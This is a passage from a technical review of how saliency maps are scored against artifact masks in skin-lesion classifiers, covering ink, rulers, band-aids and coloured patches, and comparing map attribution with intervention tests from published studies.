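Some scores use only the brightest part of the map, such as the share of the most salient pixels that lie on the artifact. Pfau and colleagues counted how many of the brightest 2% of pixels were on ink. The chance level is again the area share, as long as the brightest pixels could fall anywhere. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), which scores maps of everyday photographs in a similar way, cautions that a large mask contains more of these pixels by chance.

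This score cannot be high for a small artifact. The 10-pixel ink dot, for example, can contain at most 8% of the brightest 2% of pixels. The CLEVR-XAI study avoids this limit by taking only as many of the brightest pixels as the mask contains (500 for a 500-pixel mask) and reporting the fraction inside the mask, so a perfect map scores 1 whatever the size of the artifact.

The pointing game reduces the map to its brightest pixel. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) counts a hit if this pixel lies on the object and reports the percentage of hits over many images. It also widens each object's outline by 15 pixels so that coarse maps could be compared fairly. This margin makes little difference for a dog, but it turns a 10-pixel ink dot into a disc 40 pixels across, with 16 times the area and therefore 16 times the chance level.

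The score expected by chance also depends on where objects tend to lie. In one of the photograph collections that Zhang and colleagues used, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%. LRP scored 68.1% on one of their networks, which is worse than this rule that ignores both the image and the network. In skin images the lesion is usually near the middle and the ruler near the edge, so a map that is always bright in the middle would do well at finding lesions and badly at finding rulers, whatever the classifier relied on.

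The peak and the share of attribution inside a region can also rank classifiers differently. Asare and colleagues compared the Grad-CAM maps of two networks on 500 polyp images, in which the polyp covered 15.4% of the image on average. The peak fell inside the polyp in 86.8% of images for the first network and 72.8% for the second, but the share of attribution inside the polyp was slightly higher for the second, at 57.5% against 55.3%. Similarly, an artifact can receive a large share of the attribution and still count as a miss in the pointing game because the peak is on the lesion.

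### Overlap after thresholding

Another approach turns the map into an outline of its own. The researcher keeps every pixel above a cut-off, calls this set B, and computes the Jaccard index, also known as intersection over union:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the artifact covers a fraction a of the image, B covers a fraction b, and B's position is unrelated to the artifact, J is about ab / (a + b − ab). Wherever B is placed, J is at most the smaller area divided by the larger.

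The measured overlap depends heavily on the cut-off applied to the saliency map. In *On the overlap between Grad-CAM saliency maps and explainable visual features*, Nunnari, Kadir and Sonntag (2021) compared Grad-CAM maps with masks on 1,963 dermoscopic images. The masks outline patterns that dermatologists look for inside a lesion, such as globules and streaks, not artifacts. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and tried cut-offs in steps of 0.1. The cut-off with the highest average overlap ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the pattern and the classifier. For the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines, it was 0.5 with one classifier and 0.3 with the other.

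For one melanoma from their study, J varies widely with the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0, the whole image counts as highlighted, so J equals the outlined patterns' share of the image area, 0.064. For the VGG16 network, J rises to 0.243 at a cut-off of 0.6, then falls to 0.059 at 0.9, slightly worse than highlighting everything. The cut-off also affects the comparison between networks. At 0.2, VGG16 and ResNet50 nearly tie, with 0.171 and 0.156, but at 0.6 VGG16 scores almost twice as high, with 0.243 against 0.127.

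The best average overlap that Nunnari and colleagues report is 0.143, for moles that VGG16 misclassified, though single images reached 0.797. They chose the cut-offs on the same images they scored, which somewhat inflates the averages. For comparison, the best networks trained specifically to outline the patterns dermatologists use reached only about 0.307. A low overlap here does not prove that Grad-CAM is unfaithful, because the classifier may not use those patterns. The study also found that no single cut-off suits every target, so an artifact auditor can fix the cut-off on separate images, report results across the whole range of cut-offs, or use the artifact share, which needs no cut-off.

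The Jaccard index also penalizes a map for highlighting only part of an artifact, even if the classifier uses only that part. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) inserted a black surround into skin images, leaving a circular view like that through a microscope, and used LRP to locate where networks detected the surround. The overlap was consistently low because the networks responded mainly to the border of the circle. If the black area covers 30% of an image and a map highlights only a strip inside its edge that covers 3% of the image, the artifact share is 100% but the Jaccard index is only 0.10.

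The table lists the value each score would have for a ruler that covers 4% of the image. The pointing game is calculated without an added margin.

| Score | Chance level | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact share | 4% | 100% |
| Mean attribution per artifact pixel, divided by the image mean | 1 | 25 |
| Share of the brightest 2% of pixels on the ruler | 4% | 100% |
| Share of the brightest 20% of pixels on the ruler | 4% | 20% |
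| Pointing game | 4% | 100% |
| Jaccard index with the brightest 20% of pixels | 0.03 | 0.20 |

### Where artifact masks come from

Errors in the mask cause errors in all of these scores. Drawing masks by hand is the most direct method, but it is slow. Colour rules are faster and work for some artifacts. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a 2021 paper on removing bias from melanoma classifiers, used colour thresholds to sort images by artifact. The thresholds found many but not all of the ink markings. They failed on rulers, probably because hairs have similar pixel values, so the researchers sorted those images by eye.

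A segmentation network, which labels every pixel as artifact or background, can learn from a few masks and then produce masks for a large collection of images. Pfau and colleagues trained one on 300 ink masks. They made each mask by applying three colour rules to the image and keeping the result that looked best. On inspection, the network seemed as good as a person on 95% of images, but they had no hand-drawn masks to measure its errors against.

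Inserting an artifact digitally gives an exact mask, because the software can record which pixels it changed. *GraphDerm* (2025) inserts rulers this way, using 19,627 ruler-free images from ISIC 2019 as backgrounds. The results may not apply to real rulers, whose designs differ widely in their effect on a classifier.

Some researchers derive the mask from the saliency method itself. Pahde and colleagues (2023) train a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate images with the artifact from images without it. This gives a direction in activation space that represents the artifact, such as a band-aid. They then run LRP backwards from that direction to the pixels and convert the resulting map into a mask. With this mask, they measure how much relevance LRP assigns to the band-aid in its explanation of the diagnosis.

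Making the mask with LRP is circular if the question is whether LRP can find band-aids. Any part of the band-aid that LRP cannot highlight is missing from the mask, so it never counts as missed. For example, a black ruler tick that receives no relevance because its input value is zero would be absent from both the map and the mask. The procedure is more defensible for comparing one network before and after a correction, because the relevance for the diagnosis can fall while the mask stays the same. The low overlap for the inserted black surround shows how incomplete such masks can be.

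Lesion masks made from a classifier's own saliency maps can include artifacts. Attia and Mukherjee outline lesions by thresholding these maps, and they have to suppress rulers first, because a highlighted ruler would otherwise become part of the lesion mask. An audit using a mask that included the ruler would count attribution on the ruler as attribution on the lesion. Even with rulers suppressed, the average Jaccard index against 2,332 outlines drawn by dermatologists was 0.422.

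### The ISIC 2019 artifact masks

In 2026, Wegley and colleagues published an archive of masks for hair and for the dark corners, ruler marks and ink they had counted in ISIC 2019. Auditing these artifacts takes much less work with the masks.

Annotators traced the ink by hand in image-editing software. For dark corners, they fitted a circle to the clear part of the picture and marked everything outside it. Three reviewers then checked the ink masks, two checked the dark-corner masks, and senior investigators settled disagreements.

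ChimeraNet, a segmentation network, produced the hair and ruler masks, and annotators corrected them where they saw a need. On HAM10000, the network labelled 98.23% of pixels correctly, largely because most pixels are background, but its Jaccard index was only 0.65. A mask with that index could, for example, miss 35% of the true artifact pixels, and attribution on those pixels would count as outside the artifact.

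Hair and rulers also share one mask file, so an auditor has to separate them before computing a ruler's artifact share. The archive has no masks for band-aids or coloured patches. The ruler count is uncertain. *GraphDerm* screened the same 25,331 images for visible rulers and kept 19,627, which implies it removed 5,704, far more than the 3,445 with ruler marks in the archive. *GraphDerm* may have applied a stricter standard, or the archive may lack masks for many rulers.

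Even an accurate outline of an artifact can be too tight. A gradient map may highlight the skin beside a ruler tick as strongly as the tick itself, so a mask that stops at the tick's edge would exclude half of that signal. Widening the mask by a few pixels fixes this, provided the auditor recalculates the area share for the wider mask.

### Controls

A score above the area share does not show that a map reflects the classifier's use of the artifact. Rulers and ink have sharp edges, which a map might highlight in any network. The most informative control is a second classifier trained without the correlation between artifact and diagnosis. Pfau and colleagues built a training set without this correlation. In their original data, ink appeared in 48% of ordinary moles and 76% of actinic keratoses, a precancerous skin condition. They kept all the inked images and added half as many without ink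 in each class, so about two thirds of every class had ink. If both classifiers give ink the same enrichment on the same test images, the enrichment is no evidence that the first one learned the shortcut. Removing the correlation does not guarantee that the second classifier ignores the artifact, so the auditor should confirm that it does with an intervention test.

To control for position, the auditor rotates the ruler mask by 180 degrees, so that it covers a similar area on the opposite side of the image, and computes the score again. If the ruler receives 24% of the attribution and the empty skin opposite receives 20%, the map is mostly highlighting the edges of the picture. The rotated mask must not touch the lesion or another artifact. Rotation doesn't work for dark corners, because the rotated mask covers the same corners, but the auditor can instead place the mask on images without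 dark corners.

A random map shows how much a score can vary by luck, but only if it is as coarse as the real map. If each pixel of a 224-pixel-wide image gets an independent random value, an artifact that covers 4% of the image nearly always receives between 3.9% and 4.1% of the attribution. With random values on a 7 by 7 grid, a compact artifact of that size fills about two cells, and its share can easily be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Shuffling the cells of the actual Grad-CAM map is better still, because it keeps the same values and changes only their positions. Repeating the shuffle many times gives a range of scores for that image, and the auditor can count the artifact as highlighted only if the real score exceeds, say, 95% of them.

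## Do saliency maps highlight surgical ink when it changes the diagnosis?

Surgical ink is a good artifact for testing saliency maps because researchers have photographed the same moles with and without it and measured how the diagnosis changed. The few maps published for those photographs highlight the ink where it raised the melanoma score, but not where the score stayed the same. However, the comparison covers only four moles. No published study appears to have counted how often any method misses ink that changes the diagnosis or highlights ink that doesn't.

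### Moles photographed before and after marking

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues tested 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas. They photographed each mole before and after marking the skin with gentian violet. For the melanomas, they added the ink digitally. They ran all the images through a classifier approved as a medical device in Europe, a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images.

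The ink raised the mean melanoma score of the moles from 0.16 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as the classifier labelled 17 of the 107 moles malignant without ink and 58 with it. The ink therefore coincided with a change from benign to malignant for at least 41 harmless moles. Slight differences in angle or lighting between photographs can also shift a score, but they would be unlikely to push 41 moles in the same direction.

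Sensitivity rose from 95.7% to 100%, which is one more melanoma out of 23. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and moles and so left much of their ranking unchanged. Each AUC comes from a set in which either all the lesions have ink or none do. In a clinic, some lesions have ink and others don't, so a marked mole could outrank an unmarked melanoma more often than 0.922 suggests.

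The team also cropped the marked images to remove the ink. Specificity was then 97.2%, with 3 false positives, compared with 17 for the same moles before marking. Cropping must therefore have done more than remove the ink. It also removes other surroundings and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, so comparing marked with cropped images would overstate the ink's effect.

Winkler and colleagues published plain gradient maps for four of the marked moles. In two of them, the ink had barely changed the melanoma score, and the map did not highlight the ink. In the other two, the score had risen sharply, and the ink dominated the map. All four maps therefore correctly indicated whether the ink had substantially changed the score.

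This agreement is informative because the four maps differ. Violet ink stands out against skin whether or not the classifier uses it, so a method that only traced sharp edges would probably have highlighted the ink in all four.

Still, four moles are very few. A method that matched the classifier's behaviour only half the time would get four randomly chosen moles right one time in 16, and these four were illustrations, which are weaker evidence than a random sample. The researchers also gave no score for how much attribution fell on the ink, so the reader has to judge by eye. They used only one method, so we can't tell how Grad-CAM, integrated gradients or LRP would have done on the same photographs.

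The abstract presents the maps as evidence that the markings caused the extra false positives, but the paired photographs show this far more convincingly. The study is more useful to auditors of saliency methods if they use the photographs to test the maps. They could plot each mole's change in score against the enrichment of the ink for all 107 pairs, then count the misses and false alarms. Nobody seems to have published such a plot. The classifier is proprietary, so it is difficult for outsiders to do this with the original network, but they can run the same photographs through another one.

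### The same moles and a deliberately biased classifier

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei got the images from the Heidelberg team behind the ink study and ran them through another network for *Skin Deep Unlearning*. To make sure the classifier relied on ink, they removed every benign lesion with ink beside it from a pool of 35,574 ISIC training images and added many randomly altered copies of the malignant lesions with ink. Every lesion with ink in the resulting data was malignant.

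Over six training runs, the biased classifier had an average AUC of 0.990 on the unmarked lesions and 0.902 on the marked ones. This drop of 0.088 is nearly twice the commercial classifier's drop of 0.047. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei also trained a corrected version using Learning Not to Learn. In this technique, a second output predicts from the network's internal features whether the image contains ink, and training adjusts those features to make that prediction fail. The corrected classifier had an AUC of 0.991 without ink and 0.957 with it.

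They then compared the biased classifier's gradient maps for an unmarked and a marked image of the same lesion. In the marked image, they saw fewer highlighted pixels in the lesion and "potentially more" where the ink was. The hedge is appropriate because they did not score the maps, and gradient maps are speckled. Fewer highlighted pixels in the lesion would not prove that the classifier relied on ink, because the attribution could have moved to bare skin.

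This should have been an easy case, because the classifier's training data contained no benign lesion with ink. If a gradient map cannot clearly show ink in this classifier, it is unlikely to show a weaker shortcut. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei mention saturation as a known weakness of the method and suggest trying Grad-CAM. Saturation is a plausible cause because several strokes of ink can be redundant in the same way as the two ink dots discussed earlier.

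In the map of the corrected classifier, the brightest pixels seemed to lie on the lesion again, and Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei took this as a sign that the classifier had learned not to use the markings. Yet its AUC still fell by 0.034 when ink was present, about two fifths of the original loss, and they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the correction is imperfect. A team that looked only at the map would have thought the problem was solved. Because the AUC describes the whole test set, the classifier may have ignored the ink in the pictured image, in which case the map was accurate for that image but a poor guide to the rest.

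### Average saliency on ink across a dataset

Pfau and colleagues tried using the average attribution on ink over a whole validation set in place of inspection by eye. They worked with 12,563 clinical images (ordinary photographs taken without a dermatoscope). Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses, which fell into seven classes: melanoma, ordinary moles, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis, seborrheic keratosis (a harmless, often brown growth) and everything else. About two thirds of the images contained ink that clinicians had used to mark where to take a biopsy.

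The team trained three copies of DenseNet-121. The first was trained on the original data, where some classes had more ink than others, the second on the balanced data described above, and the third on inked images only. In the second and third datasets, ink is equally common in every class, so its presence alone cannot help the network predict the class. The three copies had similar mean AUCs (0.757, 0.746 and 0.753), so differences between their maps are unlikely to reflect differences in diagnostic performance.

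Ink may have harmed the first network's performance. Its AUC was 0.773 on images without ink and 0.744 on images with ink, while the balanced network's AUCs were 0.744 and 0.746. However, the two groups of images show different lesions, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the AUCs. This is much weaker evidence that the network relied on ink than a pair of photographs of the same mole with and without ink.

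Pfau and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM and competitive gradient × input. The second method computes gradient × input for every class and keeps a pixel's value only if it is more extreme for the explained class than for any other. This removes pixels that matter equally to several diagnoses. The team averaged the attribution over the ink pixels, put each network's values on a common scale and compared the seven classes.

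If a method highlights ink only because ink has sharp edges, it should do so about equally in every class, whereas if the network uses ink to tell classes apart, some classes should have more attribution on ink than others. The variance in ink attribution between classes was 0.007 for the network trained on the original data and 0.003 for the one trained on balanced data. The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (P = 0.33).

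The test was unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect. The reported P value is consistent with a comparison of seven class averages from each network. With so few values, one variance would have to be nearly six times the other for the standard F test to find a significant difference, and here the ratio was 2.3. The result therefore doesn't show whether the maps track the bias. Pfau and colleagues add that even a real drop would be ambiguous, because some bias might remain in the balanced network without appearing in its maps.

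Melanoma had the most attribution on ink in the first network, possibly along with ordinary moles and seborrheic keratosis, which is also odd because these three classes had the least ink in the training data. Ink appeared in 58% of melanomas, 48% of moles and 58% of seborrheic keratoses, against 66% to 76% of the other classes. A network that had only learned how often ink goes with each diagnosis would have treated ink as evidence for actinic keratosis or basal cell carcinoma.

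By elimination, the researchers suggest that the network confuses ink with dark pigment. To test whether the ink's appearance carried any information, they trained another network on images showing only the ink. Its accuracy was 28%, no better than always guessing the most common class.

If the network mistakes ink for pigment in the lesion, ink is not a shortcut in the usual sense. Balancing the amount of ink in each class would not obviously correct that mistake, so the balanced network's lower variance is some evidence against this explanation, though it may be due to chance. The distinction matters to an auditor because balancing the data is a reasonable response to a learned correlation, but a network that mistakes ink for pigment may need training on many more images in which the ink is clearly beside the lesion.

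### Does saliency on ink predict wrong diagnoses?

An auditor would like a saliency map to identify the images that the classifier gets wrong because of ink. To test whether maps can do this, Pfau and colleagues sorted the validation images by how much attribution fell on ink. They measured accuracy on the 10% of images with the least, then repeatedly added images with more and measured accuracy again. For this analysis, they trained the network on a version of the original data with 8,000 more images.

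As the researchers added images with more attribution on ink, accuracy fell for lesions other than melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (Kendall's τ = −0.889) and rose for those two classes (τ = 0.806). Kendall's τ ranges from −1 for a perfectly steady fall to 1 for a perfectly steady rise. The researchers conclude that the network uses ink as evidence of melanoma or seborrheic keratosis, so it misclassifies other lesions because of the ink and wrongly relies on ink to classify these two correctly.

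This is the most interesting result in the paper, and it would be valuable if it held up, because one cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a correct diagnosis was based on ink. I would not put much weight on the P values, though they are below 0.0001.

Each group of images contains all the earlier groups, so the points on the curve are not independent. τ measures how steadily accuracy changes, not how much.

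The same two curves could also appear if removing the ink would change no diagnosis. Each map explains the class the network predicted. Suppose that maps for melanoma and seborrheic keratosis highlight anything dark, including ink, because both lesions are usually dark. Images assigned to either class would then have more attribution on ink, whatever the reason for the prediction. For other lesions, these predictions are always wrong, so accuracy would fall as attribution on ink rises. For true melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, they are often correct, so accuracy would rise. Only an intervention test could distinguish the two explanations, and the paper does not include one for ink.

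The results also depended on how the researchers summarized the maps. For both Grad-CAM and competitive gradient × input, they tried the average attribution on ink and the share of the brightest 2% of pixels that fell on ink. Over the whole validation set, competitive gradient × input with the brightest pixels predicted errors best, but with the average it did not predict them. One of the two Grad-CAM versions also failed to predict errors.

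The other test was whether attribution on ink varied more between classes in the network trained on the original data. The brightest pixels of competitive gradient × input failed this test, although that combination had predicted errors best. Only one combination in four, a version of Grad-CAM, passed both tests. Pfau and colleagues call the error curves preliminary because the curves come from a single split of the data. They could not explain why the brightest-pixel summary did not suit the competitive method. An auditor who had picked only one combination in advance could easily have reached the opposite conclusion about the same network.

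### Erasing everything except the ink

The paper's closest equivalent to an intervention test removed everything except the ink. Pfau and colleagues replaced all other pixels in each validation image with the image's average colour, which erased the lesion. The network trained on the original data gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the images. The balanced network switched to "everything else" for 79%. The researchers regard that class as declining to diagnose, which is the sensible response to an image with no lesion.

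The contrast suggests that balancing the data made the network less likely to diagnose from ink alone, and the lower variance in the maps is consistent with this. But one percentage measures how often the diagnosis stayed the same and the other how often it switched to a particular class, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

The 52% also doesn't mean that ink determined half of the diagnoses. A network has to give some answer even for a blank picture, and if that answer is a class it already predicts often, many diagnoses will stay the same by coincidence. Erasing the ink as well would have shown how many. The experiment also shows only how ink affects the network's output when nothing else is visible. Ink might have no effect when the lesion is visible, as it would be in clinical use.

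### Later work on ink

Since 2019, research has mostly moved away from scoring saliency maps on ink. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) turned to concept vectors because a saliency map does not show which property of a highlighted object matters. A concept vector represents a property, such as a colour or texture, as a direction in the network's internal activations. They measured how the prediction changed when they pushed the activations in that direction.

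Janizek and colleagues also used concept vectors to find the influence of ink in large multimodal models, which process text and images. Two of the concepts that seemed to influence the models' predictions of malignancy were labeled "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (bleeding under the skin). The images that activated them most showed blue and purple skin markings. The researchers then added purple dots to pictures of plain skin to test whether they raised the predicted probability of malignancy. The dots had an effect on dark skin with or without worked examples in the prompt, but on light skin only without them. This test confirmed that ink still influences recent models, but the study does not show whether a saliency map would have revealed it.

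Studies that score saliency maps on skin images generally use targets other than ink. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) compares methods on 500 images from HAM10000, including 167 melanomas, but scores them against the dataset's segmentation masks. Pahde and colleagues (2025) list skin markers among the artifacts in ISIC 2019 but measure localization only for artifacts they inserted themselves. The only later score on ink comes from Pahde and colleagues (2023), who report that 18.4% of LRP relevance fell on skin markers in one network but do not report what share of the image area the markers covered.

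Wegley and colleagues have published 621 ink masks, so a lack of masks is no longer a good reason to leave this question untested. The masks cover black, purple, green, red and blue ink, including ink on hair and on the lesion, where it would be hardest to paint out. An auditor could remove the ink from the other images, record how much the classifier's score changes for each, and compare that change with the attribution inside the mask. If a classifier relied on ink in 300 of these images, each saliency method's miss rate could be estimated to within about 6 percentage points.

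## Do saliency maps highlight rulers, band-aids and coloured patches?

Relevance propagation and Grad-CAM both highlight these artifacts in some classifiers that rely on them. However, the amount of attribution on an artifact does not reliably show how much the classifier relies on it. Correcting one network removed most of its reliance on the artifact but barely changed the map. A correction to another network removed most of the attribution on the artifact, although most of the reliance remained. There is almost no direct evidence about integrated gradients or occlusion.

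### Relevance propagation on skin markers, band-aids and rulers

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network on ISIC 2019 and measured the share of LRP relevance that fell on skin markers, band-aids and rulers. They also cut each type of artifact out of images and pasted it into test images. Accuracy fell from 80.1% on the original test images to 71.8% with skin markers, 71.5% with band-aids and 68.7% with rulers.

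They then used Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) to fine-tune the network to ignore the three artifacts, one after another. RRR penalizes the network during training if small changes to the pixels inside an artifact mask would change its output. The table gives the LRP share on each artifact at each stage, with accuracy on images containing that artifact in brackets.

| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler |
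|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% (71.8%) | 45.5% (71.5%) | 24.2% (68.7%) |
| Skin marker | 13.1% (72.2%) | 35.0% (72.6%) | 21.3% (68.4%) |
| Skin marker and band-aid | 12.8% (72.3%) | 16.8% (74.6%) | 16.8% (68.6%) |
| All three | 14.6% (72.4%) | 15.7% (74.5%) | 8.5% (71.8%) |

Before any correction, the ruler reduced the network's accuracy the most, yet its share of the saliency was only about half the band-aid's. Size could explain this, because rulers are thin and band-aids are broad, but that can't be checked without knowing how much of the image each artifact covers. The LRP-derived masks described earlier can also leave out parts of an artifact.

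Comparisons within a column don't need the area share, because the artifact covers the same area at every stage. In the ruler column, the share fell from 24.2% to 16.8% after Pahde and colleagues corrected for skin markers and band-aids, before they had corrected for rulers. They suggest that the network detects the different artifacts with some of the same internal features. But in the insertion test, accuracy on images with rulers didn't improve until the last step, when they corrected for rulers directly. The earlier fall in the ruler's share is therefore not enough to show progress on rulers.

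Over the whole procedure, the shares of saliency on band-aids and rulers fell by about two thirds, but the accuracy lost to a pasted artifact fell by about a third. That loss went from 8.6 to 5.4 percentage points for band-aids and from 11.4 to 8.1 for rulers. Pahde and colleagues point out that a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion, so some of the remaining loss may have nothing to do with shortcuts. Pasting plain skin into the same places would show how much of the loss comes from covering the lesion.

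They repeated the band-aid test on two other networks. EfficientNet-B0 had almost the same LRP share on band-aids as VGG-16 (45.6%) but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, compared with 8.6 for VGG-16. ResNet-18 had a share of 33.1% and lost 6.5 points. Networks with higher shares therefore did not consistently lose more accuracy, although the differences in accuracy are small.

### A planted text that separates the map from the reliance

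Pahde and colleagues also planted an artifact with a much stronger effect. They inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10% of the melanoma training images, varying the text's size, position and angle. They then inserted the text into every test image and measured accuracy.

The uncorrected networks relied heavily on the text. VGG-16 correctly classified 86.9% of the original images and 19.1% of the images with text. The second figure is close to what a network would score by calling every image a melanoma, since melanomas make up about 18% of ISIC 2019.

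The researchers compared several corrections, including RRR and augmentive class artifact compensation (a-ClArC). a-ClArC uses the direction in activation space that represents the text, which they found in the same way as for their masks. It adds this direction to the activations of every image during fine-tuning. The later layers then receive activations that indicate text in every image, so the text no longer helps to identify melanoma.

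| Network | Correction | LRP share on the text | Accuracy with text | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% | 86.9% |
| VGG-16 | RRR | 12.0% | 32.4% | 85.4% |
| VGG-16 | a-ClArC | 75.5% | 21.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% | 89.5% |
| ResNet-18 | RRR | 16.9% | 75.7% | 84.8% |
| ResNet-18 | a-ClArC | 38.4% | 45.3% | 88.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% | 90.8% |
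| EfficientNet-B0 | RRR | 24.6% | 65.9% | 89.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | a-ClArC | 65.6% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

LRP did reasonably well on the uncorrected networks. It assigned a large share of the relevance to the text in all three, and the larger the share, the more accuracy the network lost. With only three networks, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

With a-ClArC, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with the text rose from 30.2% to 79.4%, so the correction removed most of the harm. Yet the LRP share rose slightly, from 63.9% to 65.6%. An auditor who compared the two maps would conclude that the correction had failed. The corrected map is nearly a false alarm, but the text still lowers the network's accuracy by about 8 points.

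Pahde and colleagues suggest that a-ClArC leaves the share high because it encourages the network to find other evidence but does not directly penalize using the artifact. The fine-tuning may also have contributed, since it changed only the last dense layers and the earlier layers still responded to the text as strongly as before. If the new weights made the text's positive and negative contributions cancel out, the score would barely change, but both contributions could still appear on the map.

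The opposite happened in VGG-16 with RRR. The share of saliency on the text fell from 76.3% to 12.0%, but accuracy with the text rose only to 32.4%, 53 points below the accuracy on the original images. This is the more dangerous error, because a team reading the map could conclude that it had largely fixed a classifier that still fails on most images with the text. RRR penalizes gradients inside the artifact mask, so it directly suppresses a quantity closely related to what saliency maps display.

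In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, including a coloured square in the corner modelled on the markers in skin images. Training that constrained the saliency map raised the attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on images without the shortcut rose by at most 1.6 points. Training that used the clothing masks to change the images raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

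These errors depend on the network and the data as well as the correction, so an auditor cannot know in advance how the share relates to reliance. In ResNet-18, RRR lowered the share and restored most of the accuracy. When Pahde and colleagues applied a-ClArC to an EfficientNet-B0 that estimates age from hand X-rays, the share on the planted text fell from 69.1% to 24.7%, but accuracy with the text present rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

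### Grad-CAM on coloured patches

The best-known Grad-CAM maps of an artifact in skin images are in *Interpretations are Useful* (2020), by Rieger, Singh and colleagues. They trained a VGG16 network to distinguish 19,372 benign from 2,282 malignant ISIC images. About half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones contained a coloured patch, as in the ISIC images of Nauta and colleagues.

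Rieger and colleagues trained a second network with a penalty for any contribution the patches made to its class scores. They measured this with contextual decomposition, which splits each score into the contribution of a chosen group of pixels and the contribution of everything else. They then made Grad-CAM maps for both networks. Since Grad-CAM was not used in training, it could serve as a separate check.

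The ordinary network's saliency maps highlighted the patches. The penalized network's maps assigned less attribution to the patches, wherever they were in the image. The two networks' maps were very similar for malignant lesions and for benign lesions without a patch.

This comparison uses the same images and changes only the network, so the patches' bright colours and sharp edges cannot explain the difference. Rieger and colleagues noticed that patches received less attribution when their colour was very different from light skin, perhaps because the network identified them more easily. These patches should have received more attribution if Grad-CAM simply highlighted conspicuous objects.

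The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence of reliance on the patches. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the ordinary network and 0.89 for the penalized one. On all test images, it was 0.93 and 0.94. These differences are small, though larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviation below 0.006). The full test set could not expose the shortcut because it contained no malignant lesions with patches, so a network that called every patched lesion benign would be right about all of them.

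Nauta and colleagues ran the missing intervention test by training VGG16 with the code and settings of Rieger and colleagues, then editing the test images. When they pasted patches beside malignant lesions, sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191, and the classifier's prediction changed from malignant to benign for 69.5% of the malignant lesions in this test. They excluded images in which the patch overlapped the lesion, which reduced the set from 492 to 361.

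Removing patches had a smaller effect on the diagnosis. When Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the patches in benign images, the predicted probability of melanoma or another cancer rose in 99.7% of them, by an average of 0.268. Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so the classifier still labelled most of these lesions benign without the patch. They think patches may tend to appear beside lesions that are clearly benign anyway.

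Together, the two studies suggest that Grad-CAM was correct to highlight the patches. A faithful map for this kind of classifier should show some attribution on the patch in nearly every benign image that has one, and usually on the lesion too. However, the link between the studies is indirect. Nauta and colleagues made no saliency maps and used a new network, with smaller input images and an AUC of 0.89 instead of 0.93. Rieger and colleagues showed selected examples and did not count how often the map missed a patch.

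That count would now be fairly easy to make, because Rieger and colleagues have published their patch masks and Nauta and colleagues their code. Their test set is a random fifth of the patched images, about 1,800 in all. For each image, one could compare the attribution on the patch with the change in probability after the patch is removed.

### Three methods on the same patches

In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) scored how well saliency maps highlight coloured patches. They trained a VGG16 network on ISIC 2019 and made maps with the input gradient, Grad-CAM and LIME. (They abbreviate "input gradient" as IG, which elsewhere usually stands for integrated gradients.) Their score is the percentage of patch pixels whose attribution exceeds the average over all the test maps.

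Grad-CAM scored 35.2%, the input gradient 33.2% and LIME 63.6%. The chance level may differ between methods, so LIME does not necessarily find patches twice as well as the other two. For this score, the chance level is the fraction of all pixels above the threshold. If the gradients were normally distributed noise around zero, and negative values were set to zero, as Friedrich and colleagues do, about 35% of pixels would exceed the average. The input gradient's score is therefore close to that of noise. Grad-CAM's maps are smoother, so this calculation does not apply to them, but 35.2% is not obviously above chance either.

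LIME's score probably reflects its use of whole regions. If a patch forms its own region, all of it falls either above or below the threshold, so a score of 63.6% could mean that LIME highlighted the whole patch in roughly two thirds of the images and missed it in the rest.

Friedrich and colleagues then trained networks with several corrections and scored the maps again.

| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
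|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.2% | 35.2% | 63.6% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on the input gradient (RRR) | 16.6% | 27.4% | 58.9% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 0.9% | 34.7% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 25.5% | 5.4% | 67.4% | 87.9% |
| Extra copies of images with the patch pixels randomized | 32.7% | 36.6% | 61.5% | 87.5% |

Rieger and colleagues also used the penalty on contextual decomposition. Grad-CAM's score on the patches fell from 35.2% to 5.4% after this penalty was applied, which agrees with the maps in their paper, but LIME's score rose slightly. An auditor using Grad-CAM would report that the network had stopped using the patches, while one using LIME would report no improvement.

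The accuracy figures do not show which of them is right. Friedrich and colleagues removed images with patches from the test set, so their test accuracy does not measure how a patch affects the diagnosis. They take the lower scores as a sign that the corrections improved the explanations, but without an intervention test they cannot show that the classifier also relied less on patches.

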